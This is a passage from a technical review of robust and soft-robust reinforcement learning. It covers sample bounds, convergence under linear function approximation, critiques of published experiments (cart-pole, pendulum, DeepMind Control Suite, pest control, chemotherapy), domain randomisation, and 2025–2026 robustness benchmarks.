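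The other factors depend on the uncertainty set. According to the survey *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), matching upper and lower bounds exist for total-variation sets, while some other sets can require at least as many samples as the ordinary problem. Yang, Chen and Chi (2026) find in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* that even within one family of sets, the number of extra samples needed depends on the required accuracy. For total-variation sets of radius σ, the sample requirement has one term similar to that of the ordinary problem and a second term for robustness. The second term appears only when the permitted error is small relative to σH₀, where H₀ is the nominal model's version of H. With a larger permitted error, solving the nominal problem can be enough.

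Penalised evaluation can require many more samples. The sample bound of Zhang and colleagues contains the square of exp(β/(1 − γ))/β, so with γ = 0.9, raising β from 0.1 to 1 multiplies the bound by about 660,000. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) proves upper bounds for recursive entropic risk, which gives the same values for policies that do not randomise. The exponential growth in these bounds matches that of the known lower bounds, so it is unavoidable in the worst case, even with a simulator that can be reset to any state.

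The same literature casts doubt on another part of Zhang and colleagues' bound, which also rises as β approaches zero. In place of their factor, *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) has

L = (exp(β/(1 − γ)) − 1) / β.

With γ = 0.9, L is 17 at β = 0.1. As β goes to zero, L falls to 10 and the problem becomes an ordinary one. A small β gives little protection, but it does not make learning harder, at least with such a simulator.

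### Function approximation

With many states, the agent can't store a separate value for each one. Linear approximation represents V(s) as a sum of features times coefficients, and usually no choice of coefficients satisfies the Bellman equation exactly. Temporal-difference learning looks for an estimate that stays the same after a Bellman update followed by a projection, which replaces the updated values with the closest ones that the features can represent. The closest values have the smallest average squared difference from the updated values, weighted by how often the agent visits each state.

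In ordinary evaluation, the combination of update and projection converges because averaging over next states and projecting cannot increase the weighted distance between two value estimates, and discounting shrinks it. This argument holds only if the agent visits each state as often as it would under the model being evaluated. The robust operator instead shrinks the largest difference between two estimates in any state. Projection can enlarge that difference, so the combined update may diverge.

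Tamar, Mannor and Xu gave a condition in 2014 that rules this out. For some κ below 1, every model p in the set must satisfy

γ p(s′ | s, a) ≤ κ p₀(s′ | s, a)

for all states and actions, where p₀ is the nominal model. The robust updates of two guesses then differ by at most κ times their average difference over next states in the nominal model, so the ordinary argument goes through with κ in place of γ.

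This is a severe restriction. For a machine with nominal p = 0.75 and γ = 0.9, no transition may be more than about 1.11 times as likely as in the nominal model, so the set can only include values of p from about 0.72 to 0.83. That range is narrower than the confidence region from 100 observed steps. With γ = 0.99, it shrinks to about 0.748 to 0.757. Li, Hu and colleagues also cite a proof that the condition can fail for sets based on divergences such as relative entropy, whatever the discount factor.

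For mixtures of listed models, their own method does not need the condition. It converges to the robust value, up to approximation error, for any discount factor below 1 and however far apart the models are. Mandal and colleagues avoid the condition by freezing the target. The agent fits its coefficients to targets from an old estimate, which it replaces only at the end of each block of updates. Their proof can then use the contraction of the exact robust operator from one block to the next and treat the projection as a bounded error. The target networks in DQN and MPO use the same idea, but the proof covers only linear features, not neural networks.

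### When the samples come from the wrong model

SR-AC does not need to estimate a minimum. Derman and colleagues prove a convergence lemma for its critic, according to which ĝ converges to the mean model's average reward and the coefficients converge to the solution of that model's projected equation. But the algorithm takes its rewards and states from the nominal model, so ĝ converges to the nominal model's average reward instead.

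The repairable machine shows the effect. Its p is 0.5 or 0.9 with equal weight, and mechanics restart it with probability 0.5 per step. Let the nominal model be the good machine, with p = 0.9. It runs 0.833 of the time, so ĝ tends to 0.833, while the average reward in the mean model is 0.625. Suppose the critic has a single feature, which is 1 when the machine runs and 0 when it is stopped. The critic settles where the error in the running state is zero on average:

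1 − 0.833 + 0.7V − V = 0.

This gives V = 0.56. The correct value is 1.25 in the mean model and 1.67 in the nominal model, so the critic has learned neither value.

The actor then moves in the wrong direction. In the earlier example, gentle running earns 0.8, keeps the machine running with probability 0.9, and has an advantage of 0.05 under the mean model. With V = 0.56, the estimated advantage is (0.8 + 0.9 × 0.56) − (1 + 0.7 × 0.56) = −0.09, so SR-AC would learn to avoid an action that is better under its own objective. The lemma and the convergence theorem that relies on it therefore apply to the algorithm as written only if the nominal and mean models agree.

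The discounted versions, soft-robust DQN and DDPG, do not use ĝ, so they avoid errors in estimating it. If the agent stores a separate value for every state and action and keeps visiting all of them, the soft-robust target leads to the correct values wherever the samples come from. With function approximation, how often the agent visits each state matters again. In an example with two states and no rewards, every true value is zero, and the approximate values are c and 2c. From either state, the process moves to the second state with probability 0.1 or 0.9, weighted equally, and otherwise to the first. The probability in the mean model is 0.5, so with γ = 0.9 the target is always 0.9 × 1.5c = 1.35c.

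In the first state, the error is 0.35c, which pushes c away from zero. In the second, the error is −0.65c, and the feature doubles its effect to −1.3c. If the agent visits both states equally often, as in the mean model, the second effect is larger and c shrinks to zero. If the nominal probability is 0.1, the agent spends 90 per cent of its time in the first state. The average change is proportional to 0.9 × 0.35c − 0.1 × 1.3c = 0.185c, so c grows without limit.

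The condition of Tamar and colleagues would also exclude this case. Applied to the mean model alone, it requires γp̄ ≤ κp₀, but the move to the second state is five times as likely in the mean model as in the nominal one. A soft-robust learner that collects its data in the nominal model is therefore subject to the same kind of restriction as a robust one, except that only the mean model has to satisfy the condition.

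A simpler solution is to collect the data in the mean model. At each step, the agent samples a model according to the weights and draws the next state from it. The rewards and state visit frequencies then match those of the mean model, whose values the agent is trying to learn, so the standard convergence theory for linear features applies. This requires simulators that can each continue a run from a state another simulator reached.

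## Experiments with robust and soft-robust agents

Most experiments in this field train an agent, change the transition model and record how much reward the agent still earns. They test the policies that an evaluation method leads to, not the accuracy of its value estimates. The post-decision surprise test of Lobo and colleagues is an exception, because it compares predicted returns with actual ones. An agent can also perform badly because of problems in learning, even if its criterion was sensible.

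### The choice between a startup and teaching

Derman and colleagues first tried SR-AC on their career example, where each episode is one choice followed by success or failure. They compared SR-AC with an ordinary actor-critic, which they call aggressive, and a robust one that computes its errors with the worst model. Each agent trained for 3,000 episodes in the nominal model, where the probability of success p is 0.8, and then ran 600 test episodes at each of several values of p.

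The ordinary agent earned the most when success was likely but fell below the other two when it was not. An agent that always founds the startup would show this pattern, since the startup is the best choice only if p is above about 0.51. The robust agent's reward hardly changed with p, but it stayed below the soft-robust agent's.

The criteria alone cannot explain why the robust agent earned less than the soft-robust one. The earlier calculation showed that exact robust evaluation also picks the intermediate career, so the two agents would earn the same. But Derman and colleagues label the teaching rewards "robust" and the intermediate career's rewards "soft robust", so they evidently expected the robust agent to choose teaching.

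One possible cause is that the minimum of sampled outcomes is a biased estimate of the worst expected outcome, and the bias is downward. Suppose the robust agent draws one outcome from each of the five models and keeps the worst. It then records a success only if all five draws succeed, which has probability 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.0084. At that probability, teaching is worth 17 and the intermediate career −57, so the agent would teach. The paper defines the robust error with exact expectations but does not say how the program computed them.

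The critic could also be the cause. It has five features for seven states, and the rewards run from −100,000 to 100,000. In the worst model, the intermediate career beats teaching by only 210, so an error of about 0.1 per cent of the reward range could reverse their ranking.

### Poles and pendulums

In the second task, a cart balances a pole by pushing left or right. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each step the pole stays up, to a maximum of 200. The nominal pole length is 0.3, and the uncertainty set has five lengths drawn around that value. Derman and colleagues trained ordinary, robust and soft-robust versions of DQN in the nominal model and tested them on a range of lengths.

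The ordinary agent did well near the nominal pole length and worse at more extreme lengths, while the robust agent's score stayed steady. The soft-robust agent beat the robust one near the nominal length and the ordinary one on longer poles. With a second set of random weights, however, the soft-robust agent performed much like the robust one. Where it falls between the other two therefore depends on the weights.

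The third task is to swing a pendulum up and hold it upright. The force can take any value in an interval, so the agents use DDPG. The uncertainty set contains ten masses around a nominal mass of 2. Each agent trained for 5,000 episodes and was then tested for 800 episodes at each mass. The ordinary agent's score dropped suddenly below the robust agent's at some masses. The soft-robust agent was less sensitive to the mass than the ordinary agent and scored higher than the robust one.

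But Derman and colleagues counted only the best 200 episodes in these scores, because results varied so much between episodes. If this means the best 200 of the 800 tests at each mass, an agent that fails three times in four can score as well as one that always succeeds. This is a strange way to measure robustness, since it leaves out the failures that a robust agent is supposed to prevent.

The paper also does not report how many times each agent was trained. Two training runs of the same algorithm can produce quite different policies, so some of the differences between agents in all three tasks may be due to chance.

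### Nine simulated control tasks

Mankowitz and colleagues ran a larger study on nine tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated physics problems. For each task, they chose three values of one physical quantity, such as the length of a pole or a thigh, as the uncertainty set. They tested the agents on three values that had not appeared in training. Each agent trained for 30,000 episodes in the nominal simulator, and they repeated the experiment five times.

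The robust version of MPO beat the ordinary version in all nine tasks. The soft-robust version beat the ordinary one in every task except Cheetah, where a two-legged robot runs, but it did not beat the robust version. The results were similar with and without the entropy penalty. In one walking task, the robust agent learned to drag a leg, while the ordinary agent walked with a regular gait.

The robust and soft-robust agents see three possible next states for each transition, so they might have outperformed the ordinary agent only because they had more data. To check this, Mankowitz and colleagues trained the ordinary agent on three times as many episodes in two of the tasks. Its performance did not improve, and sometimes got worse because it fitted the nominal simulator too closely.

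Another experiment used a simulated robotic hand that turns a cube to a given orientation. The robust agent did better than the ordinary one, especially with small cubes, but the experiment did not include a soft-robust agent.

### Where the tests lie

The choice of test values favours the robust agent. In the main experiments, the nominal model always has the smallest value in the set, and most of the test values lie beyond the largest one:

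| Task | Quantity | Training values, nominal first | Test values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | Pole length | 1.0, 1.025, 1.05 | 1.15, 1.2, 1.25 |
| Cartpole Balance | Pole length | 0.5, 1.9, 2.1 | 2.0, 2.2, 2.3 |
| Cartpole Swingup | Pole length | 1.0, 1.4, 1.7 | 1.2, 1.5, 1.8 |
| Cheetah Run | Torso length | 0.4, 0.45, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.325, 0.35 |
| Hopper Hop | Calf length | 0.32, 0.33, 0.34 | 0.4, 0.45, 0.5 |
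| Hopper Stand | Calf length | 0.32, 0.33, 0.34 | 0.4, 0.475, 0.5 |
| Pendulum Swingup | Ball mass | 1.0, 1.1, 1.4 | 1.5, 1.6, 1.7 |
| Walker Run and Walker Walk | Thigh length | 0.225, 0.2375, 0.25 | 0.35, 0.375, 0.4 |

Of the 27 tests, 21 lie past the far end of the training range, three lie inside it, and the three for Cheetah lie on the other side of the nominal model. If a task gets harder as the value increases, the worst model in the set is usually closest to the tests. The robust target then relies mainly on that model, while the soft-robust target gives it a weight of one third.

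In the earlier choice between the machine and a sure return of 2.5, the robust owner took the sure return and the owner who used the mean model took the machine. Which owner earns more depends on the values of p used in the tests. At p = 0.3 and p = 0.4, which are worse than anything in the set, the machine earns 1.37 and 1.56, so the robust owner earns more in both tests. If the test values are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, the owner with the machine earns more in two thirds of the tests, because the machine earns more than 2.5 whenever p is above 0.67.

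Mankowitz and colleagues saw a similar reversal when they started the tests at the nominal model and moved gradually away from it. The soft-robust agent led at first and fell behind as the changes grew. They list pole lengths between 0.5 and 1.9 metres for these tests, all within the training range, and six pendulum values, only one of which is outside it, although they describe the tests as reaching well outside the training set. So the soft-robust agent can fall behind the robust one even between the models it trained on.

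Where the test lengths fall may also explain the result for Cheetah. The nominal torso length is 0.4, the other two training lengths are longer, and all the test lengths are shorter. Averaging over longer torsos does not prepare an agent for shorter ones. But the robust agent trained on the same lengths and still beat the ordinary agent, so guarding against the worst case can help even with changes that training did not cover.

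Mankowitz and colleagues varied both the set and the nominal model in two tasks. For the pendulum, they tested at 1.5 to 1.7 and changed the third training value from 1.4 to 1.2, 1.3 and 2.0. The robust agent did better the closer this value was to the test values. For the pole, they tested at 2.0 to 2.3 metres. Performance was nearly optimal when the third value was close to the test values and dropped when it was 3.5 metres, although the robust agent still did much better than the ordinary one. Extending the set too far can therefore also reduce performance.

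Moving the nominal model closer to the tests helped the ordinary agent. In Cartpole Balance, all three agents did about equally well when the nominal pole was the middle or longest one in the set. In the pendulum task, the middle value was still far from the tests, and the robust agent kept a large lead. Part of the robust agent's advantage in the main results therefore comes from training the ordinary agent at the end of the range farthest from most of the tests.

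In practice, the transition models may have to be learned from data. Mankowitz and colleagues trained models on between 100 and one million recorded transitions for each pole length or pendulum mass, and used these models as the robust agent's uncertainty set. With little data, the models were too inaccurate and the agent did badly. With more data, it did better than an agent that used the true simulators, and with the most data the two did equally well. Mankowitz and colleagues suggest that slightly wrong models help because their errors act as small adversarial disturbances during training.

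### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation, which is common in robotics, is a simpler way to use several simulators. Each episode runs in a simulator drawn at random, and an ordinary algorithm is trained on all the resulting data.

Mankowitz and colleagues used the same three models for domain randomisation as for their robust agent, and the robust agent did significantly better on both the pole and the pendulum. Using 100 models improved domain randomisation on the pendulum, but it still did not beat the robust agent, which used three.

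They also explain how their soft-robust agent differs from domain randomisation. The soft-robust agent averages the targets from the different models and then computes one squared error, whereas domain randomisation computes a squared error for each model and averages the errors. They say that this leads to different gradient updates. But for the same state, action and reward, the gradients are identical. Let yᵢ be the target from model i, ȳ the average of the n targets, and Q the current estimate. Then

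(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − Q)² = (ȳ − Q)² + (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)².

The last term is the variance of the targets. It does not depend on Q, and the targets come from a frozen copy of the network, so this term has no effect on the gradient. For example, if the targets are 4, 6 and 11 and Q is 5, the average squared error is 12.67 and the squared error against the average target is 4. Both have a derivative of −4 with respect to Q.

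The difference must therefore come from which states and actions the agent samples. The soft-robust agent acts only in the nominal simulator and asks every model for a next state from each state it visits. (Averaging several next states also makes each update less noisy, but it does not change the average update.) With domain randomisation, by contrast, the models in which the agent visits a state most often have the most influence on that state's value. If dᵢ(s, a) is the frequency of state s and action a in model i, the agent in effect learns the values of the model

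p̃(s′ | s, a) = Σᵢ wᵢ dᵢ(s, a) pᵢ(s′ | s, a) / Σᵢ wᵢ dᵢ(s, a).

The machine's expected discounted number of steps in the running state is 1.82 if p = 0.5 and 10 if p = 1. Weighting each p by these numbers gives a pooled survival probability of (1.82 × 0.5 + 10 × 1) / 11.82 = 0.923 and a value of 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.923) = 5.91. This value is the average return V_A, whereas the mean-model value is 3.08.

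The same holds for any fixed policy if the agent stores each state's value separately and weights its data by discounted visits. Under the pooled model, the agent then visits each state exactly as often as it does on average under the separate models, so the expected return from the start is also the same. Domain randomisation is therefore better than the mean model for estimating the average return when the true model stays fixed.

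In practice, most algorithms do not discount the later steps of an episode when they sample data, which distorts the estimate. In 200-step episodes, the good machine runs for all 200 steps and the bad one for about two. The pooled survival probability is then 201/202, and the learned value is 9.57, far above 5.91.

Domain randomisation aims at good average performance over the training models, but most of the tests by Mankowitz and colleagues lie beyond the most extreme training model. This helps explain why it did worse in their experiments. Their results do not show which method is better when the tests come from the same distribution as the training models.

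### Pest control and chemotherapy

Lobo and colleagues tested the mean-CVaR criterion on two problems where the uncertainty comes from limited data. In the first, a farmer decides each period whether to use a pesticide and how strong it should be. The state is the number of pests in the traps, from 0 to 50, and the reward is the value of the crop minus the cost of the pesticide.

Lobo and colleagues fitted a population model to 300 transitions from a single episode and drew 100 possible transition models from the posterior. They set α = 0.7 and λ = 0.5, so half of the score is the average return over all 100 models and half is the average over the worst 30. Those 30 models therefore have 65 per cent of the weight.

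They compared three policies by the returns they earn across the posterior:

- The policy that is best in the mean model had the highest average return, but also a substantial probability of losing more than $5,000.
- A robust policy designed for the percentile criterion reduced the risk of losses but lowered the average return.
- The mean-CVaR policy, which they found with the exact mixed-integer program, gave a better compromise between average and poor returns.

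Lobo and colleagues then varied λ to trace the trade-off between average return and return in bad cases. Both the exact program and the faster rectangular approximation did better than two earlier robust methods. Those methods have no λ, so the researchers imitated its effect by shrinking the methods' uncertainty sets.

All of these returns come from the posterior, not the true process. The true pest population follows a logistic model, in which growth slows as the population rises, but the fitted model assumes exponential growth. The comparison shows how well each policy handles the uncertainty in the posterior, but a policy that does well here could still perform poorly on the true process because the fitted growth model is wrong.

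The second problem is a simulator of tumour growth, in which the agent decides each month whether to give chemotherapy. Lobo and colleagues compared the rectangular approximation with robust and mean-model versions of soft actor-critic. They trained five agents with each method on 100 models from the posterior and tested them on 50 others. They recorded the average return and the CVaR at α = 0.9, which is the average return over the worst five test models.

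For some values of λ, the mean-CVaR agent beat both competitors on both measures. On the training models, raising λ improved the worst returns and lowering it improved the average, as intended. On the test models this pattern did not fully hold, so choosing λ does not reliably produce a particular balance between the two on new models.

The agents in this comparison also differ in both criterion and learning algorithm, so the effects of the two are mixed. The mean-CVaR agent uses linear value iteration, while the other agents use neural networks and a bonus for random actions. A fairer test would use the same algorithm with all three criteria, as Mankowitz and colleagues did with MPO.

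### Recent benchmarks for changed dynamics

These three studies date from 2018 to 2020, and each used its own tasks and tests. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) puts 17 robust and 6 ordinary algorithms into one library, whereas earlier benchmarks such as RRLS and Robust-Gymnasium mainly supplied tasks. Its main comparison covers 20 of the algorithms and 220 changes to the environment, in tasks that include walking, handling objects and driving. Every algorithm trains five times, and each test has 20 episodes.

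The score is 0 at a low reference return for the task and 100 at a high one. On average, the robust algorithms beat the ordinary ones by 10.3 points under the mildest changes, but by only 5.1 under the most severe. Robust training therefore gave the smallest absolute gain under the most severe changes, where a user might want it most.

When Chen and colleagues changed only the dynamics, the strongest online algorithm was domain randomisation combined with soft actor-critic. The robust agent won in the study by Mankowitz and colleagues, but the two studies compare different things. The library's only algorithm with a worst-case Bellman update over transition models learns from a fixed dataset, while the domain-randomised agent can train in altered simulators. The closest online competitor to domain randomisation, which trains against an adversary that pushes the robot with external forces,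 also uses a different base algorithm. Chen and colleagues attribute the scores partly to the strength of the base algorithm.

The library contains no agent that learns from the mean model, so it cannot show whether the advantage Derman and colleagues found near the nominal model persists in a larger comparison.

*Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) examines how widely to randomise the dynamics during training, comparing no randomisation with four increasingly wide ranges. A wider range exposes the agent to more kinds of dynamics, but makes the task harder to learn and leaves less experience of each. The best range depended on the task and the algorithm, and randomisation did not consistently favour one type of algorithm.

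Robustness depends on the kind of change as well as its size. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025) tests a method that learns from fixed datasets under changes to a robot's movement and body shape, and under adversarial disturbances. The method was more robust than its competitors overall, but it performed less well with a new body shape when the training data included changes in movement but not in body shape.

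Training on some kinds of change can make agents more robust to others. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies domain randomisation to AI agents that use software tools, varying the observations, actions and rewards during training but not the tools' responses. The training still closed 27 per cent of the performance gap caused by changes to those responses.

Robustness to changes in transitions does not guarantee robustness to errors in what the agent observes, because an uncertainty set of transition models does not cover those errors. In a test by Chen and colleagues, a robot that works from camera images kept 95 per cent of its performance under the largest change in gravity, but only 33 per cent when the images were badly blurred.

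RAMU is the method in the library closest to the mean-CVaR approach. It applies a risk measure to the uncertain transition model in each Bellman target, for both the reward and a separate safety cost. Chen and colleagues tested RAMU and SPiDR on a humanoid robot and on an arm that opens a drawer. SPiDR adds a penalty to the safety cost where models' predictions of the next state differ. On the drawer task, SPiDR and plain domain randomisation both reached 99.6 per cent of the top score, but SPiDR stayed within the limit on joint strain in 84 per cent of episodes, while domain randomisation never did.
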